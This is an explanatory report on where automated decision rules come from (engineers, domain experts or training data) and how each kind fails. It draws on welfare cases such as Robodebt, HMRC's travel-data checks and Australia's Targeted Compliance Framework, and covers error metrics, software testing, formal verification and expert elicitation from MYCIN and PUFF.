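# Three sources of rules for AI systems (engineers, experts and data) and how each one fails

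## What a decision rule is and the three places it can come from

A decision rule is a procedure that turns facts about a case into an output. The facts might be a patient's age and blood pressure, or the savings and address on a benefit claim. The output might be a score, a flag that sends the case to a person, or an action such as stopping a payment. Mathematically, a rule is a function, and in the simplest case the same facts always give the same output. Such a rule treats two people with identical records the same way, even if they differ in ways that nobody recorded.

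Any AI system that sorts, scores or decides contains at least one decision rule, which can come from one of three sources. Engineers can write the rule directly as program logic, usually from a law, a policy or a technical requirement (a coded rule). People who know the field can supply it from their own judgement, even if someone else programs it (an expert rule). A training procedure can also fit it to past records (a learned rule). Rules from each source fail in different ways, and a check that works well on one kind can be useless on another.

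### One rule in three versions

A benefits office that receives 10,000 claims and has the staff to review about 500 needs a rule for choosing which ones to review. These figures are invented.

For the coded version, an engineer reads in the regulations that nobody with more than £10,000 in savings may claim. They write one condition that flags a claim if the savings on record exceed £10,000. The engineer doesn't have to estimate anything, and anyone can check the code against the regulation.

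For the expert version, the office asks its most experienced caseworkers what makes them look more closely at a claim. They name rent higher than declared income (3 points), a bank account changed in the month of the claim (2 points), an address shared with another open claim (2 points) and an unanswered letter (1 point). A claim with five or more points gets a review. None of these things is against the regulations, and the points summarize what the caseworkers have learned from years of reading files.

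For the learned version, a program receives the records of 20,000 past investigations, each labelled "overpaid" or "not overpaid", and searches for the weights that best reproduce those labels. A common method, logistic regression, adds the weights of a claim's features to a starting constant and converts the sum *z* into a probability of overpayment, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the constant is −4, the weight for high rent is 1.2 and the weight for a new bank account is 0.7. A claim with both features has *z* = −2.1, or a probability of about 11%. The office reviews only claims above 15%, so it would not review this one.

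With £4,000 in savings, the same claim passes the coded rule. The caseworkers' scorecard gives it 3 + 2 = 5 points and flags it, while the learned rule lets it pass at 11%. All three rules are working as designed. The coded rule checks whether the claim breaks one condition, while the other two estimate how much it resembles claims that went wrong before. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls this kind of estimate risk profiling, meaning an assessment of how likely a person or group is to break a rule, made without a concrete suspicion against the individual.

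Governments have used all three kinds of rule. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, and in 2024 it began using travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the Home Office compared claimants with airline passenger data and reported to HMRC anyone who appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. This rule is a simple threshold that required no training data.

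The Dutch employment agency's *fraudescorekaart* (fraud scorecard) looked much more like the caseworkers' version, with fixed risk variables and weights. It produced scores for hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients over about two decades. According to *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, nobody ever validated those scores externally, and indicators such as "risk neighbourhood" relied on subjective interpretation.

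The British Department for Work and Pensions' Universal Credit Advances Model is an example of a rule learned from data. The department trained it on the outcomes of past requests for an advance on a first benefit payment, and it estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent.

In both British cases a person makes the final decision, and the Department for Work and Pensions does not tell its staff that a model sent them the case. But a rule can do damage well before then. HMRC's staff suspended payments by hand as soon as they opened an enquiry.

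### The OECD's two routes, and why one of them needs splitting

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and later explained the new wording in a memorandum (OECD, 2024). The memorandum describes a "model" as the core component that produces outputs from inputs, which is close to what this report calls a decision rule. People build a system from one or more models, "developed manually or automatically" from human input, data or both. The knowledge, rules and code that people supply during development count as input, so a hand-written rule base can fall under the definition, as a neural network does.

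Machine learning, the automatic route, builds the model from training data without explicit instructions from a human. On the manual route, humans supply both the knowledge and the vocabulary for it. A companion post, OECD's *What is AI?*, credits part of the resulting intelligence to the "knowledge engineer", the person who writes the knowledge into the system. Its example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, which were enough for it to play legal moves, but it found good moves largely by calculating ahead.

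"Manual" rules can come from engineers or from experts, and chess shows the difference. The rules of chess are in a book, and a programmer who has never won a game can copy them correctly. Advice on which positions are worth having has to come from people who play well. An engineer translates a written requirement, so a reviewer can compare the code with the text. An expert supplies knowledge that no document holds, so a reviewer can compare it only with other experts' judgment or with later results. The two kinds of rule can look identical in code. Stanford HAI's *What is an Expert System?* describes expert systems, a kind of AI program from the 1970s, as running mainly on if-then rules that hold knowledge from specialists. A tax calculator, which implements written law, is also full of if-then rules.

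HMRC found out how different the two are in practice. In the pilot, experienced compliance staff took each travel match and checked payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain. This sounds like a lookup. In fact the staff had to weigh gaps in pay, occupational pensions, employers who might be international, and whether the claimant was a company director, since a director's payroll entry is weaker evidence of living in the country. They took out 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC found 61% of the remaining claimants ineligible, against 54% of all the matches. (It kept paying the 527 without an enquiry, so some of them may have emigrated after all.)

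The experienced staff were not available for the wider rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. After complaints, it trained the new staff in a simplified payroll check, which put 5,327 claimants back on payment automatically. HMRC considered this check less robust than the original. Anyone could apply the 12-week condition, but the experienced staff's judgement was hard to teach, and some of it was lost.

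### Rules with more than one parent

A rule learned from data can look like one an expert wrote. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and a program can learn one from data. The result might be "if rent exceeds income and the bank account is under 30 days old, flag", which a caseworker could easily have written. The OECD mentions decision-tree learning as a case where symbolic AI, the kind that looks hand-built, uses machine learning. The program learned the 30-day threshold from past records, so if those records are skewed, the threshold is too, however readable the rule is.

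A scorecard can also come from both experts and data. For example, caseworkers may choose the warning signs, and a program then fits the points to past investigations. If an important sign is missing, the caseworkers left it out, but a sign that carries far too many points probably reflects a problem in the records of those investigations.

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, uses a mixed rule of this kind. As Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* explains, its risk scores come from logistic regression, so the weights come from data. The variables were selected from a much larger pool. The agency recalculates the scores every month, for more than 32 million people according to *CAF*, a page by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. CNAF released the source code of its current algorithm on 15 January 2026, while a case against it was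 before France's highest administrative court. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net welcomed the release but called it insufficient. That seems right for any rule with fitted weights, because the code can show what a weight is, but the reason for it lies in the training data.

Language models make the three sources even harder to tell apart. Amnesty International's academic reviewers pointed out that people increasingly rely on these models to define the rules in rule-based systems. A condition drafted this way looks like any other coded rule, but there may be no regulation or expert behind it.

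### Three questions for any rule

Whatever a rule's source, it is worth checking whether the data is complete and correct, whether the rule treats some groups unfairly, and whether it was built for the task it is now used for.

Coded rules can also fail because of bad data. They have no training data, but they read input data every time they run. HMRC's travel data recorded people's intention to travel, so someone who cancelled a trip because of illness could appear to have left the country. The first rollout used only flight data, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned. Even a perfect implementation of "absent for 12 weeks or more" would have flagged all of these people, so more testing of the code would not have helped.

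The same gap shows how a coded rule can affect some groups more than others without mentioning any group. Residents of Northern Ireland who flew out and came back through Ireland crossed a land border that the data did not cover, so the rule was more likely to flag them wrongly. Officials usually check learned rules for such effects by comparing groups statistically. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff then rejected referred requests from both groups at about the same rate.

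Fit to the task is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a rule need not state its purpose. The OECD's example is a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop". The designer wants to obey the law and avoid accidents, but neither aim appears in the rule. HMRC had a similar problem when its pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months but its first rollout covered five years. Nobody had planned the change, and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun. The 12-week threshold stayed the same, but a long absence four years ago is poor evidence of where someone lives today, and some of the flagged claims were for children born after the absence.

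All three kinds of rule can fail on all three questions, but the source of a rule still matters a great deal to anyone who has to find and repair a fault, because it determines whether to reread the regulation, go back to the experts or examine the records. The source does not matter for Amnesty International's main recommendation, which is that states prohibit profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security, whether it is "data-driven or rule-based".

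### Counting the errors

Suppose 200 of the office's 10,000 claims are wrong, meaning the claimant is getting too much. The rule flags 500 claims, and 100 of those are wrong.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,400 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 400 correct claims the rule flagged are false positives. The 100 wrong claims it missed are false negatives. The base rate, the share of all claims that are wrong, is 200/10,000, or 2%. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are wrong, is 100/500, or 20%. Recall, the share of wrong claims that the rule catches, is 100/200, or 50%. The false positive rate, the share of correct claims that get flagged, is 400/9,800, or about 4.1%.

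This rule flags 4.1% of honest claimants, yet 80% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. An agency could truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second. Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either, because this rule gets 95% of claims right (9,500 of 10,000) and a rule that never flagged anybody would get 98%.

The gap between 4.1% and 80% comes from the base rate. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

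precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If recall stays at 50% and the false positive rate at 4.1%, precision rises to about 58% when 10% of claims are wrong and falls to about 6% when 0.5% are wrong. So an office that takes over a rule from another office where overpayment was more common should expect a larger share of the claims it flags to be false alarms, even if the rule's recall and false positive rate stay the same.

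Real programmes can usually report precision, because staff investigate the flagged cases. For HMRC's travel matches, it was 54% in the pilot and 38% in the first rollout, with about 3% of the rollout cases still open. HMRC attributed the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so the standard of proof changed as well as the rule's performance. HMRC also ended payments to people who never answered its letters, and the published categories don't list them separately, so presumably some of the people counted as "ineligible" just did not reply.

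Recall is harder to measure, since nobody investigates the claims that the rule didn't flag. The office can estimate it by checking a random sample of them. If it reviews 950 of its 9,500 unflagged claims and finds 10 wrong, it can estimate that the rule missed about 100 and that recall is therefore about 50%.

The Department for Work and Pensions refers a random control group to its staff, mixed in with the high-risk cases, and reports that its model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than the random sample. In the invented office, the equivalent ratio is 20% divided by 2%, or ten times. Such ratios are hard to interpret without the base rate. Three times better than chance could mean that 3% of flags are right where 1% of requests are fraudulent, or that 60% are right where 20% are fraudulent. Amnesty International calls comparison with random selection a "shallow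 and unreliable" measure of effectiveness when the question is whether profiling is discriminatory. Even if one doesn't accept its whole case, the 3% example is a problem because 97 of every 100 people flagged are innocent.

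## Rules written by engineers: how they are built, how they fail and how they are tested

The benefits office's rule is one line of code that flags a claim if the savings on record exceed £10,000. Turning the regulation into that line and using it to decide a claim takes five steps, each of which can go wrong in a different way. The office has to interpret the requirement, work out the logic, write the code, feed it data and act on the output.

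An engineer first has to decide what counts as savings, which is difficult for joint accounts. If the regulation counts only half of a joint account, but the engineer misreads it and writes a rule that counts all of it, the program will apply that rule to every couple who claims.

The logic specifies what the program does in each situation. Some claims have no savings figure, so they are neither above the limit nor below it. If nobody thought about these claims, they are an omitted case. The program will still do something with them, usually whatever the programming language does with a blank.

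Code can only use facts that a computer can get. Suppose the office knows a claimant's balance from last April but not on the day of the claim. Using April's figure assumes that balances barely change in between, which is false for many people. A separate problem is that the April figure might itself be wrong because of a typing error at the bank, just as HMRC's airline records were wrong about people who had cancelled their trips.

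A rule can give the right output for years and then fail because nobody updated it. If the government raises the limit to £12,000 and nobody edits the code, the office will flag people who are entitled to claim.

Programmers also make simple mistakes, such as typing "at least" where the regulation has "more than". Ordinary software testing is good at catching these but much worse at catching the other faults, because in those cases the program does what its programmers intended. Two Australian welfare systems ran for years with faults of this second kind.

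### Robodebt: a false assumption about income

Australian income support depends on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures cover a whole year. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used the yearly figures to look for people who had under-reported their earnings, in a scheme known as Robodebt.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The program averaged a person's annual employment income over the year's fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. Anyone who couldn't received a demand for repayment.

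For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, or A$26,000 in total, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. The program averages the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. This adds A$1,000 of imaginary income to each of the 13 benefit fortnights, or A$13,000 in total.

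The size of this debt depends on how fast the benefit falls as income rises. If, for simplicity, it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight, the imaginary income reduces each payment by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425. The department then demands 13 × 425 = A$5,525 from someone who owes nothing.

A person who was on benefits all year could get a false debt too. If they earn A$800 one fortnight and nothing the next, and declare all of it, their average is A$400 a fortnight. In the A$800 fortnights, the average is below the reported figure, so the comparison produces no debt, but it produces no refund either. In the 13 fortnights without earnings, the average is A$400 too high, which at the same invented rate produces a debt of 13 × 125 = A$1,625.

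A person's benefit for a fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight, but Robodebt used their average fortnightly income over the year instead. The two are equal in every fortnight only if income never changes. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data as an expert for the later public inquiry, wrote on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year: fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment payment and 5–10% of those on parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

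So the assumption was false for at least nine in ten of the people it mattered to. The data came from the Department of Social Services and went back to 2010–11, so officials could have checked the assumption before the scheme began, either against the data or by asking students. Deanna Amato, who brought the test case that ended the scheme's legal defence, had worked full-time for half the tax year and then claimed a student payment for the other half, much like the person in the worked example.

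*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a full inquiry, estimated that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put the number of victims at more than 500,000, presumably using a wider definition.

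The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The scheme was over by then, as the government had stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

Better software testing would probably not have prevented any of this, because lawyers had already compared the rule with the statute and found the fault before launch, but their finding didn't reach the people who could have stopped the scheme. The Department of Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission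 investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared. The other intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, during a 2017 inquiry. That inquiry concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme ran for more than two more years.

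### The Targeted Compliance Framework: a failure to update

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments, job searches and other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy and another agency, Services Australia, makes the payments. A largely automated computer system has run the framework since 2018.

A missed task without a valid reason usually earns a demerit. After five demerits, the person is assessed, and if they are found able to meet their requirements, they enter the "Penalty Zone". The first failure there costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the person loses the payment altogether and has to wait four weeks and reapply.

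Under section 42AF(2) of the relevant act, the department's secretary "must" reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who had persistently failed their obligations without a reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that even if there was no excuse, an official now had to consider whether cancelling was the right response to the person's failure. Somebody might, for example, miss a morning appointment and turn up later the same day.

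The old rule is easy to code: if the failures are persistent and there is no reasonable excuse, cancel the payment. Under the new law, the same two conditions only raise a question for a person to answer. The agencies did not change the software or the instructions. When an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment at once. Officials did not consider the new question, and the system had no step where they could.

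The count appears in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025): 985 decisions cancelling the payments of 964 people, from the day of the amendment until the department stopped on 4 July 2024. (The figure 9,642 comes from text copies of the Ombudsman's report, in which footnote mark 2 runs into the number 964.)

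Another 45 people later had their payments cancelled under a different section, which covers people who fail to get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. The department had paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024, but the system kept making them. This second failure to update was embarrassing because everybody knew by then that the system might not follow a change of policy.

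#### How two agencies missed one word

The department's policy staff meant the amendment to support what the agencies were already doing, and in April 2021 they told Services Australia that no processes would change. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". After the meeting, the department wrote that it understood there would be no effect on Services Australia, which raised no further concerns. Inside the department, the policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automatic cancellations worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the amendment did.

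The quality checks repeated the same mistake. The department's software tests compared the system with its business rules, the written instructions for what the system should do. Nobody had updated those instructions to reflect the amendment, so a system that cancelled every time would pass. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the legislation didn't support, but they believed it supported automatic cancellation. The Ombudsman concluded that they would therefore probably not have found the error.

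Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman thought the department should have acted once it had the draft. That seems clearly right, because leaving someone already below the poverty line with nothing for four weeks by mistake was worse than the government losing some benefit payments through a mistaken pause.

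The share of people with no excuse who kept their payments at the third failure is a crude statistic, but it could have exposed the problem much earlier. If officials are really exercising discretion, that share should be above zero. Here the system's design made it zero. A zero doesn't prove that discretion is missing, but it is a good reason to check who is exercising it.

#### No path from the law to the code

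The government also commissioned Deloitte to examine the computer system. The consultancy's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) found no documented path from the statute through the business rules to the code. The business rules mixed requirements of the welfare programme with instructions for keeping the software running, which made them hard to compare with the law. The system was designed around a rules engine, a component meant to hold the rules in one place, but programmers had repeatedly bypassed it with hard-coded fixes. This left thousands of lines of duplicated, conflicting and needlessly complex code. Deloitte found no evidence that the system had ever included a function for discretionary decisions, and declined to give assurance about the decisions the system produced.

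The missing path matters most when a law changes. If the path existed, an engineer could search for "42AF(2)" and get a list of every instruction and line of code that depends on it. Instead, somebody has to remember which ones do, and the people who drafted the amendment didn't know enough about the software to do that.

On 26 October 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations resumed two of the powers it had paused, to cancel payments when people don't reconnect within four weeks and to suspend payments when people refuse work. The power behind the 964 cancellations is still on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), Simon Duggan, the department's secretary, expected that power to return in the first quarter of 2027, with people involved in key parts of the decision. The department's *An update on the Targeted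 Compliance Framework* (2025) gives some idea of what those people will consider, including the risk of homelessness and experience of domestic violence.

In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and several other welfare groups objected to the October restart, arguing that the department had not shown how its new processes would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. By their count, more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under powers tied to compulsory activities in one year before the pause. If that is right, a fault in 1% of such cases would affect about as many people in a year as the "must" and "may" error did in more than two.

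### How differently do careful people encode the same law?

A small Australian experiment in late 2020 gives some idea of what might happen if two people independently turned a statute into code clause by clause, which nobody did in either Australian case.

Three legally trained research assistants independently translated four sections of the Copyright Act into Turnip, a programming language for legal rules that can mark an action as obligatory, permitted, prohibited or exempt. The sections describe when people may use copyrighted work without permission, for purposes such as study, criticism, parody and news reporting. In the second week, the assistants met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately encoded three different sections. They had up to 7.5 hours for each week's encoding.

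The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of terms two coders shared by the average number of terms in their two files. If one coder defines 40 terms, another defines 60 and five terms match, the similarity is 5/50, or 10%. The average similarity across the coders was 4.27% in the first week and 57.64% in the second.

| | Alone | After agreeing terms |
|---|---|---|
| Matching terms | 4.27% | 57.64% |
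| Matching terms after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Matching rules | 0% | 1.01% |
| Matching rules after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The first result looks less alarming after tidying, as the rows for tidying show. Tidying meant standardising capital letters, tense and small words such as "the", and fixing some rules that would not run. It raised the first week's figure from about 4% to about 40%, so much of the apparent disagreement was about how to write a name.

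Some of the remaining differences were also harmless. "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two with the same result, but the measure counts these as different. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, while another split it into many finer ones. This might or might not change an outcome. To find out, the researchers would have had to run all three versions on the same cases and compare the answers.

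The experiment can't support a general figure for how much legal coders disagree. It had only three participants, who already worked together. They encoded different provisions in each of the two weeks, and some provisions may be easier than others. No comparison group skipped the meeting, so practice and easier text could both have contributed to the rise. The coders could also consult the agreed list of terms while they worked, so their terms would be expected to become more alike.

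Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the two Australian agencies agreed completely about what the 2022 amendment meant for their processes and were wrong. The experiment supports the modest practical point that a shared glossary makes separate pieces of legal code much easier to combine, though people with the same training still structure rules very differently when they have one.

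### Tests for coded rules

An engineer who suspects one of these faults can choose from several tests, most of which cost far less than repaying half a million people.

#### Tracing each line to its source

For every line of code that affects a decision, the engineer records the provision it implements, the date of that version and the person who interpreted it. A reviewer then checks the record for provisions with no code, which may be omitted cases, and for lines with no provision, which the programmers added and should have to explain.

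Robodebt's division by 26 would have been such a line, because the Social Security Act required a different method of calculating income. The engineer would have had to leave the source blank or cite a provision that didn't fit.

Tracing is also the main defence against failure to update, because when a provision changes, engineers can use the record to find the lines that need review. Someone has to keep that record current, which is tedious, and the Targeted Compliance Framework had no dedicated budget even for maintaining its core software.

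#### Decision tables

A decision table lists every combination of conditions, with one outcome for each. With *n* yes-or-no conditions there are 2ⁿ combinations, so three conditions need eight rows and ten need 1,024. A program can check a table of any realistic size for gaps (a combination with no outcome) and contradictions (a combination with two outcomes).

The Targeted Compliance Framework is an example. People with a clean record are in the "Green Zone". An official can remove a demerit after the system has recorded it, for example if the person had a valid reason. Whether someone belongs in the Penalty Zone therefore depends on whether five demerits still stand and how far the capability assessment has progressed.

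| Five demerits still stand? | Capability assessment | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pending | Wait for the result |
| Yes | Found capable | Enter the Penalty Zone |
| Yes | Found not capable | Return to the Green Zone |
| No | Pending | Stay out of the Penalty Zone |
| No | Found capable | Leave the Penalty Zone |
| No | Found not capable | Stay in the Green Zone |

The system got two of these six rows wrong. If an official removed the fifth demerit while the assessment was pending, the person entered the Penalty Zone anyway. This fault dated from 2018 and affected 88 people before the department found it in May 2024. Another fault kept 73 people in the Penalty Zone after one of the demerits that had put them there was gone.

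The first looks like an omitted case. The designers had planned for demerits to be added, but apparently not for one to disappear at that moment. Writing out the table's six rows would have taken a few minutes and forced somebody to decide how to handle it. But the table would not have helped with a condition nobody had listed. "Any circumstance that makes cancellation inappropriate" is hard to turn into columns, which is one reason to leave some discretion to a person.

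The department introduced the second fault while fixing an older one that had kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone too long. Software teams guard against this with regression testing, rerunning all the old tests after each change. Deloitte traced the new fault partly to how closely the department had followed its own regression testing procedures, and partly to the state of the code, where any change could affect distant parts of it.

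#### Boundary cases

Many errors occur right at a limit, so testers try the limit itself and the values on either side of it. For HMRC's rule of 12 weeks or more abroad, they would try absences of 83, 84 and 85 days. Only the last two should produce a flag.

Dates need more care, because a system can count the right number of days from the wrong starting day. In late September 2024 the department found that its system was cancelling payments 28 days after telling people about their failure. The 28 days should have run from the later notice, which told them to reconnect. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, people lost two days as a result. Misreading the act or choosing the wrong date field could have caused the error.

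A tester would have missed the problem by giving both notices the same date. With the first notice on day 0 and the second on day 2, the system would have cancelled on day 28 instead of waiting until day 30. A good boundary test therefore uses different dates for any two events that usually happen close together.

#### Paired cases

Testing normally requires knowing the right answer for each case, which may take an expert an hour to work out for a complicated benefit. Testers can avoid this by running two cases that differ in one fact and checking only whether the outputs have the expected relationship. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

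Two people receive benefits for the same 13 fortnights and earn nothing during them. Before claiming, one earned A$26,000 and the other earned nothing. Income from before the claim can't create an overpayment during it, so they should owe the same amount, whatever it is. Under Robodebt's method, at the invented reduction rate, the first person owes A$5,525 and the second owes nothing. This one comparison shows that the rule is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know how to calculate a benefit to make it.

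The method depends on people thinking of good relations, but some useful ones are close to common sense. For example, a claimant who reports the same facts in a different order should get the same result, and one who earns one dollar more should not lose a thousand.

#### Independent double coding

Two teams encode the same provisions separately and run both programs on thousands of real or invented cases. Where the outputs differ, at least one team is wrong or the law is unclear, so a lawyer reviews the case. Comparing outputs avoids the trouble with names and rule structure that dominated the copyright experiment.

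If each team has a 5% chance of misreading a clause, and the two chances are independent, both will misread it only 0.25% of the time. Even then, they may misread it in different ways, which would reveal the problem. But independence is hard to achieve. If both teams start from a briefing in which "no process changes are expected", they will probably share that mistake, and the second team will add almost nothing. Two drafts by one language model will probably share mistakes too, so the second draft will add just as little.

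This is in tension with the advice to agree on terms first. If the coders settle the meaning of "fair dealing" together, their files will match better, but they will lose a chance for disagreement to expose a misreading. A sensible compromise is for the teams to agree on names and data formats beforehand, interpret the terms separately, and then meet to discuss any differences.

#### Code beside the statute

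In some programming languages, the program includes a record of which source text each rule comes from. In Catala, which researchers designed for encoding statutes, the programmer pastes in the text of the law and writes the code for each article underneath it. A lawyer can read the two together without a separate technical document.

Catala also follows the way statutes are usually built, with a general rule and then exceptions. Ordinary programs often put exceptions in a long chain of conditions whose order matters, so adding one exception can disable another without warning. In Catala, the author attaches each exception to a particular rule. If two exceptions apply to the same case and nothing determines which takes priority, the program stops with an error. In Turnip, the coder states which of two conflicting rules is stronger, and if nobody has done so, the program reaches no conclusion.

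This layout would have helped with the 2022 amendment. Whoever pasted in the new section 42AF(2) would have seen "may" above a line of code that always cancelled. But they would have had to notice the mismatch themselves, because the computer treats the statute as plain text and doesn't compare it with the code.

### What a proof of correctness proves

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries. Formal verification goes further: it uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. If *P* is the program and *S* is the specification, the aim is to prove that

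*P*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) for every input *x*

This is very useful for a rule that decides many thousands of cases. It rules out typing errors, forgotten branches and strange behaviour at the limits, provided the specification covers them.

Such a proof would not have stopped Robodebt. A specification for the central step might have read "the income for each benefit fortnight is the year's income divided by 26". A program that divides by 26 meets this specification, and the proof would take one line. For the worker with A$26,000, *P* and *S* both give A$1,000, but the real figure is zero.

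To prove that the specification is right, someone would have to show that *S*(*x*) = *L*(*x*), where *L* is what the law requires. But the law is written in English, so a person must first translate it into a formal statement, *L*′. Proving that *L*′ matches the law would require another translation, so at some point a person has to read the statute and judge whether the formal version is faithful. In Australia that judgement is provisional, because only the courts can settle what an act means.

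Deloitte encountered this problem in the Targeted Compliance Framework. The department had described three incidents as "IT defects", but Deloitte found that two of them came from flaws in the 2018 design and that the code was working as its designers had intended. This made Deloitte more confident in the system's technical stability and less confident in its rules.

Proof can still help expose a bad specification, but only if someone thinks of a second requirement that doesn't come from the first and writes it down. For Robodebt, it could be "earnings from outside a benefit fortnight never change the income counted in it". A verification tool would fail to prove this about the averaging program, and could return the worker with A$26,000 as a counterexample. The program would then have two requirements that can't both hold, and people would have to decide which one to give up. They could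 do so quickly by checking the statute.

A proof about a system's behaviour also remains valid when the law changes. In 2021 an engineer could have proved that the Australian system always cancelled the payment after a third failure in the Penalty Zone without a reasonable excuse, as the law then required. On 9 April 2022 the proof would still have been valid, but the cancellations it guaranteed would have been unlawful.

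## Rules supplied by experts: how knowledge becomes a rule base

The benefits office's scorecard is not based on a statute, so it depends on which caseworkers the office chose, what it asked them and how well they could put their knowledge into words.

Elicitation is structured questioning that draws out this knowledge so that somebody can write it down. Knowledge engineers developed many of the methods in the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford University were building expert systems for medicine and chemistry. The office could use much the same methods today.

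### From interview to rule

The office first has to choose experts who decide such claims themselves, preferably from several branches, since caseworkers who share a building pick up one another's habits. Seniority doesn't guarantee skill, because a caseworker can repeat one mistake for twenty years if nobody tells them how their cases turned out.

The interviews begin with vocabulary. *Knowledge Engineering*, by the developers of MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, describes helping the expert organise the subject as the most difficult part of the work. The engineer knows far less about the field, and the words an expert uses with a novice are probably too crude for hard cases. If a caseworker says a claim "looks thin", the engineer has to keep asking until the caseworker names something a computer could find in the file.

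Real cases usually get more out of people than general questions do. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how engineers built PUFF, a program that interprets breathing tests, with a lung specialist and the records of 100 patients chosen to cover the range of diseases. The result was 55 rules that no medical textbook contained. On 150 other patients, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a near miss on severity counted as agreement. (This measures how well the engineers copied expert judgement, so a mistake that the program and the experts shared would count as a success.)

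Next, the engineer drafts the rules. A scorecard is quick to write and easy to use, but a given sign always adds the same number of points, whatever else is true. An address shared with another open claim gets two points even if the address is a hostel. An if-then rule can include "and the address is not a hostel", but adding such conditions makes the list of rules longer.

The expert should then see the draft in plain language. In the 1974 version of MYCIN, the user typed a rule in something close to English and rated its certainty from 1 to 10. The program translated the rule into code, then back into English for the user to approve. In one example, it turned the single condition "gram negative rod" into two, one about a dye test and one about shape. If the translation had been wrong, the user could have corrected it immediately.

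After that, MYCIN's developers worked in a cycle. The expert proposed a change, the engineer made it and reran old cases, and the two discussed anything that had gone wrong. The expert then tried new cases until one failed, and the cycle began again.

The benefits office might find an old claim that its caseworkers would certainly have reviewed but that scored only three points, two for a shared address and one for an unanswered letter. They raise the unanswered letter to three points, which brings the claim to the threshold of five. But when they rerun the old cases, the change also flags dozens of people with an unanswered letter and a new bank account, many of whom had just moved house. The caseworkers had been thinking of the letter and the shared address together, so they put the letter back to one point and write a separate rule for the combination.

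### How MYCIN reached a diagnosis

MYCIN advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and, later, meningitis. It was designed for cases where the laboratory had not yet identified the organism but had some clues, such as its shape. Van Melle reports in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* that it grew to about 500 rules. One of them, RULE036, has three conditions: the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test), it is shaped like a rod, and it grows without oxygen. If all three hold, there is "suggestive evidence" of 0.6 that the organism is *Bacteroides*, which normally lives in the gut.

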